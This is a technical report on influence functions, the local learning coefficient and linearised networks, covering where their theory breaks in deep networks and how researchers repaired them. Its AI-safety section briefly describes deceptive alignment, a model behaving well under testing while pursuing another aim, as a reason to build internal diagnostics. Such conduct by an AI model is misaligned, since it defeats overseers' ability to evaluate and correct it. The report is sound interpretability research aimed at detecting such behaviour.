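# Interpretability tools that deep networks forced to depart from their theory: influence functions, learning coefficients and linearised networks

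## What the three tools measure and what their theories assume

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the work involves computing diagnostics, which are quantities calculated from a trained network to show, for example, which training data shaped an output. Many diagnostics began as hunches that proved useful, but the three in this report came from mathematical theories. Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s and estimate how a single training example affected a model. The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built from Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry. It measures how little room a network's parameters have to change before its loss rises. Linearised networks come from the study of infinitely wide networks. They replace a network with a simpler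 model whose training can be solved exactly.

Deep networks violate assumptions behind all three tools. Researchers kept the tools but changed the formula, the quantity it is meant to estimate, or only the settings. So when one of these tools works today, it is hard to tell whether it works because the theory is right or because people tuned it until it worked.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's predictions are. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and uses it to change the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.

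The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. It describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters, where the gradient is zero if training has reached a minimum. Influence functions use the inverse of the Hessian to estimate how far the parameters would move if a training example were removed. Removing the example changes the gradient, and the inverse Hessian converts that change into a shift in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply. If the loss has no curvature in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse and the shift in that direction is undefined.

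A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. It is strongly convex if it also curves upward in every direction at least at some fixed positive rate. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, and its Hessian is invertible everywhere.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that breaks these rules has two weights, u and v, and outputs their product: f = uv. It receives the same input, 1, every time. Give it two training examples with targets 0.5 and 1.5, and let the loss on each be ½(uv − y)², where y is the target. No single output fits both, and the average loss works out as

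L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)² + ⅛.

The loss reaches its minimum of ⅛ when uv = 1, halfway between the targets. Every point with uv = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curve that includes (u, v) = (1, 1), (2, ½), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1). The loss also isn't convex, because it rises to ⅝ at (0, 0), halfway between the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The Hessian of L has the rows (v², 2uv − 1) and (2uv − 1, u²). At u = v = 1 all four entries equal 1, so the determinant is 1·1 − 1·1 = 0 and the matrix has no inverse. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by about 0.022. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 increases it by 0.00005, about 440 times less, because the second-order term is zero in that direction and only a fourth-order term remains. A minimum is called degenerate, or singular, when the loss is flat to second order in some direction. The determinant is also zero at every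 other point on the curve.

The flatness in this small example has an ordinary cause. Multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing v by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists the equivalents in larger networks. In a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers doesn't change the function. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, allow a similar rescaling of the weights on either side of each unit. If a unit never switches on for any input in the data, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's outputs on that data.

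### What each tool asks

Influence functions measure how much each training example affects the trained network. In the toy network, removing the example with target 0.5 and retraining moves the output from 1 to 1.5. An influence function predicts this shift without the second training run. It calculates how the minimum would move if the example had slightly more or less weight, and how that movement would change the output or the test loss. The resulting score is the product of the gradient of the test quantity, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the training example's loss.

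The LLC measures how constrained a solution is. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it using V(ε), the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. This volume shrinks as ε does, and the LLC is the exponent λ in the law V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ, leaving aside a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears. Around the bottom of a plain two-parameter bowl, u² + v², these parameters form a disc whose area shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1. In the toy network they form a thin strip along the curve uv = 1. Only the strip's width shrinks, in proportion to the square root of ε, so λ = ½. Any non-degenerate minimum with d parameters has λ = d/2, whatever its shape, and the degenerate minima of interest here have a lower λ. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters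 when the tolerated error, already small, is halved again. A low λ therefore means a simple solution, in the sense that much of the detail in the parameters doesn't matter.

A linearised network is used to test whether the real network behaves like a linear model. It is the first-order Taylor approximation of the network in its parameters, around a chosen point. Around u = v = 1, the toy network becomes u + v − 1. This gives 1.2 at u = v = 1.1, where the true output is 1.21, and 3 at u = v = 2, where the true output is 4. If the parameters stay near the chosen point, training reduces to linear regression, and its course is governed by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's parameter gradients on them. The toy network's NTK is u² + v², which rises from 2 at (1, 1) to 8 at (2, 2), but in the linearised network it stays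 fixed at 2. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the linearised network's outputs at any moment of training under squared loss, without running gradient descent.

### The assumptions

The table lists what each derivation requires and why. The entries for influence functions follow Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The entries for the LLC follow Lau and colleagues, except the sampler's condition, which follows Hitchcock and Hoogland. The entries for linearised networks follow Lee and colleagues.

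| Tool | Assumption | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The training loss is strongly convex | One minimum for each weighting of the data, and a Hessian with an inverse |
| | The parameters sit exactly at the minimum | A gradient of zero, from which the derivation starts |
| | The change in an example's weight is small | A first-order step is accurate enough |
| Local learning coefficient | The parameter space is closed and bounded, and the log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the parameters | The volume law and its exponent |
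| | The data are independent draws from one source and satisfy "relatively finite variance" | A link between the exponent and losses measured on a finite dataset |
| | The trained parameters are a local minimum of the loss over all data the source could produce, and at least as degenerate as any equally good neighbour | An exponent that belongs to this solution |
| | For the sampler that estimates it: a global limit on how fast the gradient grows | Convergence to the right distribution |
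| Linearised network | Very wide hidden layers with random Gaussian starting weights | Parameters that move little, and an NTK that barely changes |
| | A learning rate below a threshold | Gradient descent that stays close to the linear model's path |
| | Squared loss | The exact formula for the course of training |

The influence formula does not require strong convexity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula at a local minimum, provided that the gradient varies smoothly and the Hessian there is invertible. Their result describes how that minimum shifts, but not where a new training run would end up.

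Relatively finite variance requires two conditions. First, all the best parameters must make the same predictions. Second, for any other parameters, the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much worse they explain the data than the best ones do, must be at least some fixed multiple of the average squared log-likelihood ratio. Both conditions hold if the network can reproduce the true source of the data exactly.

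### Yardsticks

The natural way to check an influence estimate is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one example and seeing what changed. This is slow because each example requires a full training run. It is also noisy because two runs on identical data already differ, as each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. Removing one example among tens of thousands may well have a smaller effect than this variation between runs.

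Researchers mostly compare the predicted changes with the actual ones using a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which replaces each list of numbers with its ranking and correlates the rankings. A value of 1 means that the two lists have the same order, 0 means that their orders show no tendency to agree, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combined rank correlation with a form of retraining that takes less compute. Their linear datamodelling score (LDS) uses models trained from scratch on random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, so each retraining drops many examples at once. For a given test input, the attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over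 test inputs. The experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets, several training runs for each, and up to 2,000 test inputs. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) lists leave-one-out correlation and the LDS as the widely accepted tests of this kind of prediction.

Training noise pulls an LDS towards zero, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. Let s be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets, and let R be the number of training runs per subset. For ordinary correlation, the measured value is the true one divided by √(1 + s/R), and rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. They put s at 3.43 for a small image classifier trained on the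 CIFAR-10 photographs, and at 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. With five runs per subset, a common choice, a flawless attribution method would score about 0.77 on the first and 0.98 on the second. A score of 0.5 is therefore a better result on the photographs than on the text, and scores from papers that used different numbers of runs can't be compared directly. They offer a correction that estimates the noise and removes its effect, though most published scores predate it.

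More training runs will not fix the other two weaknesses. Rank correlation ignores size, so a method that predicts every change ten times too large still gets a perfect score, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. The LDS also adds up one score per example, which penalises any method that can represent examples working in combination. In that paper's experiments, which score groups of examples, one such predictor reached a rank correlation of 0.738 when its predictions were used directly, but only 0.386 when it was reduced to one score per group.

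### Four questions about a repaired tool

For each tool, how much credit belongs to theory and how much to tuning depends on the answers to the same four questions. Which assumption failed? What did researchers change in response? Did the change come from the original theory, a different theory, or trial and error? What independent test did the changed tool pass?

The toy network shows why the third question matters. Its Hessian at u = v = 1 has no inverse. Damping, the standard first repair to influence functions, makes the Hessian invertible by adding a positive number to both diagonal entries. Both 0.001 and 10 work, but the predicted effect of removing an example is six times larger with 0.001 than with 10, and the original derivation gives no basis for choosing between them. Researchers may choose a value by argument or by trying several until the results look right.

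This is why the fourth question includes the word "independent". If a researcher tries ten damping values and reports the one with the highest LDS, that LDS mostly reflects the selection. Testing the chosen value on new inputs would help, and testing it on a different network or kind of task would help more.

### Why it matters for AI safety

Safety researchers want to measure what happens inside a model partly because behavioural tests can miss some problems. Barez and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training and testing while pursuing some other aim. Internal measurements matter most for the newest and largest models, but nobody has checked the tools on them. Computing an LDS, for example, would mean retraining a frontier model a hundred times, which is not feasible.

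If a theorem backs a tool's reading and a new model satisfies the theorem's assumptions, the reading can be trusted on that model even though nobody has tested it there. Other readings rest on calibration, meaning that somebody adjusted the tool until it gave right answers on models where the answers were known. Those readings deserve trust only on similar models, and usually nobody knows how similar the models have to be. A theorem offers no more protection than calibration does if its assumptions fail on the new model or can't be checked.

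Both influence functions and the LLC have possible safety uses that depend on this point. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a training set if they can tell which documents teach the dangerous skill, but Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether influence functions can reliably find those documents. The LLC changes during training at moments that match known stages in a model's development, so it might serve as an early-warning signal. So far, researchers have matched the changes to the stages after training had finished, and nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition.

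## Influence functions and their failure in deep networks

The influence function began as a way to judge estimators. Hampel (1974) treated an estimator, such as the mean, as a function of the whole distribution of the data and took its first derivative. The derivative gives the rate at which the estimate changes as a little probability moves onto one particular value. If it is bounded, a single extreme observation can't change the estimate much, which is true of the median but not of the mean.

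Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, instead measured an observation's influence by removing it from a linear regression and seeing how far the fitted coefficients moved. A point can fit badly without having much influence. In one of his examples, which used employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 had the largest standardised error, but removing 1951 moved the coefficients the most.

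The two approaches agree in large samples, where the effect of deleting one observation converges to Hampel's derivative, as *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) recounts. However, Cook (1986) wrote that Hampel's construction had helped people design robust estimators but might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnostics that re-weight individual cases.

### Deriving the formula

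Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to neural networks. Write θ for the parameters, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on one example z, and L(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Training has produced the parameters θ*. Now give the example z a little extra weight ε and train again. The new parameters, θ(ε), minimise

L(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ).

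With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which removes z from the training set. Writing the result as θ(ε) assumes a unique minimum for each ε. If there were several, a second training run might reach a different one, and we couldn't determine which one from the slopes at θ*.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This has to hold at ε = 0 as well, which means that ∇L(θ*) = 0. In other words, training must have converged. Differentiating both sides with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

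H·θ′(0) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0,

where H is the Hessian of L at θ*. If H has an inverse, then

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

Everything up to here is exact. The approximation comes in because removing an example is a step of −1/n, not an infinitesimal one, and the formula follows the tangent line for the whole step:

θ(−1/n) − θ* ≈ (1/n)·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

This is accurate only if the change is small enough that the true path hasn't bent away from its tangent. Finally, the chain rule turns the shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on a test example:

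change in test loss ≈ (1/n)·∇ℓ(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

A positive value means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helping.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. It takes the most computation of any part of this formula, but leaving it out can give wrong results. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image of the other digit appeared harmful, although many images with the same label were actually harmful.

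### Three numbers and two weights

If we fit a single parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with the loss ½(θ − y)² on each, the average loss is strongly convex with Hessian 1, and its exact minimum is the mean, θ = 3. The gradient of the loss on the 6 at that point is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence function formula predicts that removing the 6 shifts θ by ⅓ × (−3) = −1, to 2. The minimum actually moves to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

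The error comes entirely from the size of the step. Solving for the minimum at each ε gives the curve θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), and the formula follows its tangent from ε = 0 to ε = −⅓. For linear regression, Cook had already shown that dividing the formula's shift by one minus the example's leverage gives the exact answer. Leverage measures how strongly the fit at a point depends on that point's own value, and in a mean of n numbers each has leverage 1/n. Here the corrected shift is −1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = −1.5, which is the true value. With 10,000 numbers the correction would be one part in 10,000, which is negligible.

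The chain rule adds another linear approximation. Suppose the test example has the target 2. Its loss is then 0.5 before the removal and 0.125 after. The formula predicts a fall of 1, which would take the loss to −0.5, impossible for a squared error. The approximation fails again because one number out of three is a lot to remove.

The network f = uv from the previous section fails in a different way. Its training targets are 0.5 and 1.5, and at u = v = 1 all four entries of its Hessian are 1. To remove the example with target 0.5, we need a shift (Δu, Δv) that satisfies

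Δu + Δv = 0.25.

Both rows of the matrix give this same equation, so there are infinitely many solutions, such as (0.25, 0), (0, 0.25) and (100, −99.75). More generally, *rSDNet* (2026), a paper on robust training, notes that the matrix is often singular in over-parameterised networks, and that the influence function is then not unique.

To first order, every one of those solutions raises the output by 0.25, to 1.25 (the true answer is 1.5, and the gap is again a leverage correction). The flat direction doesn't affect the output, so the predicted change in the output is still well defined, even though the predicted change in u is not. In a large network, the output on a test input can depend on combinations of parameters that the training data left free, and then the predicted change in that output is undefined too.

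Stopping early causes a separate problem. If training has only reached u = v = ½ on its way to 1, the Hessian is invertible, so the formula gives a definite answer, but the curvature along the direction in which training is moving is negative, and the answer has the wrong sign. The formula predicts that removing the example with target 1.5 will raise the output by 1.25, whereas a network fully trained without that example outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

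### The network on which it worked

Koh and Liang knew about these problems, and they also had to reduce the amount of computation. With p parameters, forming the Hessian and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, and for a billion parameters p³ alone is 10²⁷. They avoided building the matrix. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes, and repeating such products is enough to approximate H⁻¹ times the test gradient. After that, each training example requires one gradient and one dot product.

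They used two solvers. Conjugate gradients treats the inversion as a minimisation problem and goes through the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic estimation adds up the series v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …, where v is the test gradient, and estimates H from a single random training example at each step. The series converges to H⁻¹v only if H has positive curvature in every direction and the loss is scaled so that the curvature isn't too large. If the curvature is negative in any direction, the terms grow without limit.

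Influence functions worked well on a convex model. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, then removed the 500 most influential images one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes with either solver.

For their neural network test, they trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 with larger batches lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term of 0.01. The predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

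They also argued that failure to converge might not matter much. If the parameters are near a minimum but not at it, a single step of Newton's method is the sum of the influence formula and a term that comes from the leftover gradient. That term is the same whichever training example is removed, so it shifts all the predictions for a given test example equally, without changing their order. The argument applies only when the parameters are close to a minimum, and the example at u = v = ½ shows what can happen further away.

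Most of the paper's applications didn't test influence functions on non-convex models. Koh and Liang traced a hospital model's errors on children to four training patients, and found mislabelled spam emails more efficiently than by checking the emails with the highest loss. Both models were logistic regressions. They also flipped a large image network's prediction on 335 of 591 test images by making imperceptible changes to single training images, but they had frozen all of the network except its top layer, which makes the training problem a logistic regression too. The evidence that influence functions could predict the effect of retraining a non-convex network came from a network with 2,616 parameters, and the published plot showed results for only one test image.

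### Larger networks and weaker correlations

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far that result extended. They began with a problem small enough to compute the exact Hessian, so that any error would come from the formula rather than the solver. They trained a network with one hidden layer of five units for 60,000 steps on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They then picked the test flower with the highest loss and took the top sixth of the training flowers. They removed each of these training flowers in turn, each time training for another 7,500 steps from the already trained parameters.

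The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the parameters to the training loss, which adds the same positive curvature in every direction. In the two-weight network, a penalty of 0.01(u² + v²) replaces the curve of minima with two points, at u = v = ±0.99, and gives the flat direction a curvature of 0.04. Without weight decay, Basu and colleagues found a singular Hessian and had to damp it by 0.001. Damping changes only the influence formula, whereas weight decay also changes the trained network.

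Invertibility is only part of the explanation. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, analysed very wide two-layer networks under squared loss, with a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the starting weights. They proved that the formula's relative error is at least about

λ_min / (λ_min + λ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between training examples. As λ goes to zero, this goes to 1, an error of 100 percent.

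The cause is the leverage problem from the mean of three numbers, but more severe. A big network with little regularisation fits nearly every training example almost perfectly. The example's error, and therefore its gradient, is close to zero, so the formula predicts that removing it will do almost nothing. But the network fits the example so well because it trained on it, and without that training the error on it may be large. Each of the three numbers had a leverage of ⅓, whereas here every example has a leverage near 1, so the assumption of a small change fails however large the dataset is.

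This shrinks some predictions more than others, so it can affect a rank correlation, which uniform shrinkage would not. Zhang and Zhang proved a bound on the error that gets looser for rarer kinds of training example, and their experiments on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed larger relative errors where the training data were sparse. This is a problem for anyone trying to find the few unusual documents behind an unusual behaviour.

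Basu and colleagues then varied the architecture. As they widened the single hidden layer from 8 units to 50, the rank correlation on Iris fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also reduced it, and beyond five layers the parameter changes predicted by the formula were much less closely related to the real ones. They suggested that this was partly because the largest curvature of the loss rose with depth. The choice of solver mattered less. Stochastic estimation did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian on Iris, although the gap grew in deeper networks.

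Next they returned to a network like Koh and Liang's, with about 2,600 parameters. With weight decay they reproduced the good result for the most influential images, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38 depending on the test image. Agreement was much worse for 100 training images at the 30th percentile of the influence scores. Most tests of influence functions look only at the examples that the formula ranks highest, so they can detect examples it scored too high but miss important ones it scored near zero.

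The table gives their rank correlations for larger image networks. Each correlation is calculated for one test image, the one with the highest loss, across the 40 training images that influence it most. LeNet is an early convolutional network, here with 44,000 parameters, and the VGG and ResNet families are much deeper.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
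|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The general decline with depth is clear enough when the networks use weight decay, but the individual correlations are less reliable. With 40 examples, two unrelated rankings reach a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so the table can't reliably distinguish 0.26 from 0.44. Weight decay also didn't help consistently, since three of the five networks scored higher without it on CIFAR-10. Basu and colleagues suggested that each architecture may need its own setting. A deep Iris network gave some support for this, as raising its weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lifted the correlation from 0.47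 to 0.72. This sensitivity helps explain the failures, but it also means that someone has to tune the weight decay by checking the influence estimates against retraining.

Their largest test used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, and a ResNet50 with 25.5 million parameters. For two random test photographs, they removed each of the 50 most influential training photographs in turn and trained the network for two more passes through the data. The correlations between the estimated and actual effects of removal were below 0.15.

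A control run trained the original network for the same two passes without removing any photographs. The loss on one of the two test photographs fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can hide the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million. The low correlations on ImageNet are therefore very weak evidence about influence functions, because retraining did not give a reliable measurement to compare with the formula's estimates.

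### Repeating the Iris experiment

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) suspected that the measurements were part of the problem on smaller networks too. Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests for the effect of network size. Their Iris correlations used at most 25 training flowers, and a fall from 0.82 to 0.56 over so few points isn't far outside what chance can produce. Epifano and colleagues varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with five units per layer. They ran the experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth.

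Basu and colleagues used the exact Hessian over all the parameters, whereas Epifano and colleagues computed influence for the last layer only and retrained only that layer, so their result is not a direct failure to replicate. With the lower layers frozen, fitting the last layer of a standard classifier is a logistic regression on fixed inputs, which is convex however wide or deep the rest of the network is. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an effect of size there. Whether size makes the formula less accurate for a whole network is still an open question.

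The two papers agree about larger networks. Epifano and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times on MNIST and CIFAR-10, always with some form of regularisation. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST gave a significant correlation, and LeNet and VGG13 did far worse.

They blamed the validation procedure for at least part of this. Retraining usually starts from the parameters of the finished network, because starting from scratch takes too much computation. During this retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggested that the network had left its old minimum. The comparison then includes the effect of the jump as well as that of the missing example. Basu and colleagues had checked this shortcut against retraining from scratch and found similar correlations, so it doesn't always distort the results. The effect of one example also shrinks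 as datasets grow. Its share of the average loss is 400 times smaller on MNIST (1/60,000) than on Iris (1/150).

Epifano and colleagues also objected to rank correlation. They showed two sets of estimates that both scored about 0.85, although one followed the true changes closely and the other was far off. The objection is fair, but it can't explain the fragility. The scores were puzzlingly low, and a measure that gives 0.85 to poor estimates makes influence functions look better than they are.

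They correctly concluded that flawed tests provide no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations, but such tests don't show that the explanations are accurate either. Koh and Liang had presented the formula as an approximation to retraining.

Together, the two studies establish that influence functions can predict leave-one-out retraining in small, regularised networks, and that nobody had shown the same for large ones. They don't establish that width or depth causes influence functions to fail, and Zhang and Zhang's results count against blaming width alone. When they replaced the network with its kernel approximation and computed each removal exactly, the rank correlation between the predictions and real retraining on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 0.96 as the width increased from 10,000 to 80,000 units.

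The studies also don't show how much of the failure comes from the formula and how much from noisy retraining. Both papers suggested removing groups of examples, which gives a larger effect to measure. Basu and colleagues tried this briefly with a ResNet18 on MNIST, and the correlations were still between 0.01 and 0.21. This suggests that the formula is at fault, but it is not conclusive, because the formula assumes a small change and removing a group makes a larger one.

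The theoretical objections don't depend on these experiments, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues still raise them for language models in *Under the Influence* (2026). They also doubt that leave-one-out retraining is the right target, because it is noisy and tends to miss effects that examples have as a group. Bae and colleagues had questioned the target in 2022, arguing that the damped formula approximates a different quantity, in which a penalty keeps the new predictions and parameters close to the old ones.

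## How influence functions were repaired and what they now estimate

The influence formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist for most deep networks. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers replaced the Hessian with a series of matrices that a computer can invert and store. They made most of these replacements for numerical reasons, and researchers worked out what the altered formula estimates only later.

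### Damping

Damping replaces H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the formula divides by h + λ instead of h. This makes almost no difference where h is much larger than λ. Where h is close to zero, damping keeps the predicted shift finite, but its size then depends on λ and hardly at all on the data.

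Take the network f = uv at u = v = 1 again, and remove the example with target 1.5. The gradient of that example's loss is −0.5 in both coordinates, and the curvature along the direction (1, 1) is 2, so the damped formula moves each weight by

½ × (−0.5) ÷ (2 + λ) = −0.25 ÷ (2 + λ).

With damping λ = 0.001, both weights fall to about 0.875 and the network outputs 0.77. With λ = 1, they fall to about 0.917 and it outputs 0.84. Retraining on the one remaining example gives an output of 0.5. The error at λ = 0.001 comes almost entirely from the leverage problem, because removing one of two examples is a large step. The extra error at λ = 1 comes from the damping.

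The damping strength λ determines how much the Hessian H affects the influence score. When λ is far larger than every curvature, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the score is approximately a constant times the dot product of the two gradients. Researchers also use this dot product as an attribution method in its own right, and it requires no assumptions about minima.

If the Hessian has negative curvature, the damping λ must also exceed the magnitude of its most negative eigenvalue. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues found an eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet whose regularisation was only about 0.0001. Damping above 5 would make the matrix positive definite, but most of a network's curvatures lie close to zero, and damping that strong would far outweigh them.

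### The Gauss–Newton matrix

The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two parts. One part comes from the way the loss curves as the outputs change. The other comes from the way the outputs curve as the parameters change, and the slope of the loss in the outputs multiplies it. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first part:

G = average over the training data of JᵀH_yJ,

where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_y holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the network were linear in its parameters, G would be the exact Hessian.

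Researchers adopted G because it never has negative curvature when the loss is convex in the network's outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models) both meet this condition. G + λI is then invertible for any positive λ. The part that G leaves out is also small when the network fits its data closely, because the slope that multiplies it is close to zero.

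In the two-weight network, G and H are identical at u = v = 1 but differ at u = v = ½, where training has stopped early. There the Hessian has a curvature of −¼ along (1, 1), so the original formula predicted that removing the target 1.5 would raise the output by 1.25. G has a curvature of +½ in that direction, so the formula with G and λ = 0.001 predicts a fall of 0.62, which at least has the right sign.

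### Layer blocks, K-FAC and EK-FAC

G is still as large as the Hessian. Koh and Liang's iterative solvers avoid storing it, but they have to start again for every test input and may need thousands of steps. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) instead builds a compressed approximation of G once and reuses it for every test input. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse designed in 2015 to speed up training, makes two simplifications.

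The first simplification ignores interactions between layers, which makes G block-diagonal, with one block per layer. If u and v count as two layers, the matrix at u = v = 1 changes from all ones to the identity. The curvature along (1, 1) then drops from 2 to 1, so the predicted shift doubles. When the target 1.5 is removed, the predicted output becomes 0.56, much closer to the true 0.5 than the 0.77 from the full matrix.

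This improvement is luck, because two errors cancel. In this tiny dataset, the tangent-line approximation halves the predicted change, and ignoring the interaction between the layers doubles it. With thousands of examples, the tangent-line error would almost vanish but the doubling would remain. A cruder approximation can therefore agree with retraining better than a more faithful one, so agreement alone doesn't show that the theory is responsible.

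The second simplification compresses each block. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights, so its block has (MP)² entries. That is a trillion numbers when M and P are both 1,000. For one example, the gradient for these weights is the outer product of two vectors, the activations a entering the layer and the gradient s at its outputs. The block is therefore an average of Kronecker products, in which each entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

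average(aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ) ≈ average(aaᵀ) ⊗ average(ssᵀ).

This approximation would be exact if activations and gradients were statistically independent. It reduces the block's trillion numbers to two million, and inverting the two small matrices separately inverts the whole block.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, again for optimisation, recovers some of the accuracy that K-FAC loses. It keeps the eigenvectors of each K-FAC block, which are the directions along which the block stretches space, but re-measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. Damping adds λ to each measured value. The correction also helps in language models, where a layer's gradient for a passage is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words). The K-FAC factors treat the tokens as independent, but the new measurements use the whole sum. The directions themselves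 may still be wrong, because EK-FAC corrects only the curvature along them.

### Why the estimates still missed

These changes made the formula computable, but they don't explain its poor agreement with retraining. Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement into five parts. They defined a sequence of training problems that starts with ordinary retraining and ends with the influence estimate, changing one thing at each step. Here θ_s denotes the parameters at which training stopped, which may not be a minimum.

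1. Retraining without the example can start from the original random weights or from θ_s. With a strongly convex loss both lead to the same minimum, but a network may end up in different places. This difference is the warm-start gap.
2. Damping has the same effect as a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖² on moving away from θ_s. Adding the penalty produces the proximity gap.
3. If training stopped early, starting it again improves the network even when no example is missing. Replacing the training loss with one that θ_s already minimises removes this improvement, and the change it makes is the non-convergence gap.
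4. Replacing the network with its linear approximation around θ_s, and the loss with a quadratic, gives the linearisation error.
5. Using an approximate solver for the resulting equations gives the solver error.

They solved every problem in the chain for 20 randomly chosen training examples and measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved at each step. For a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the warm-start gap was 0.079, the proximity gap 0.002, the non-convergence gap 0.082 and the solver error 0.017. The linearisation error rounded to zero. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the warm-start gap was 2.97, the non-convergence gap 0.41 and the solver error 0.009. For a two-layer language model trained for only ten passes through its data, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

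The mismatch therefore came mainly from where retraining started and whether training had finished, and little of it from the calculus in the formula. Bae and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" because each is the difference between the answers to two questions about the network, so a large gap doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, and depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had reported. Removing more examples at once increased the linearisation error sharply. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

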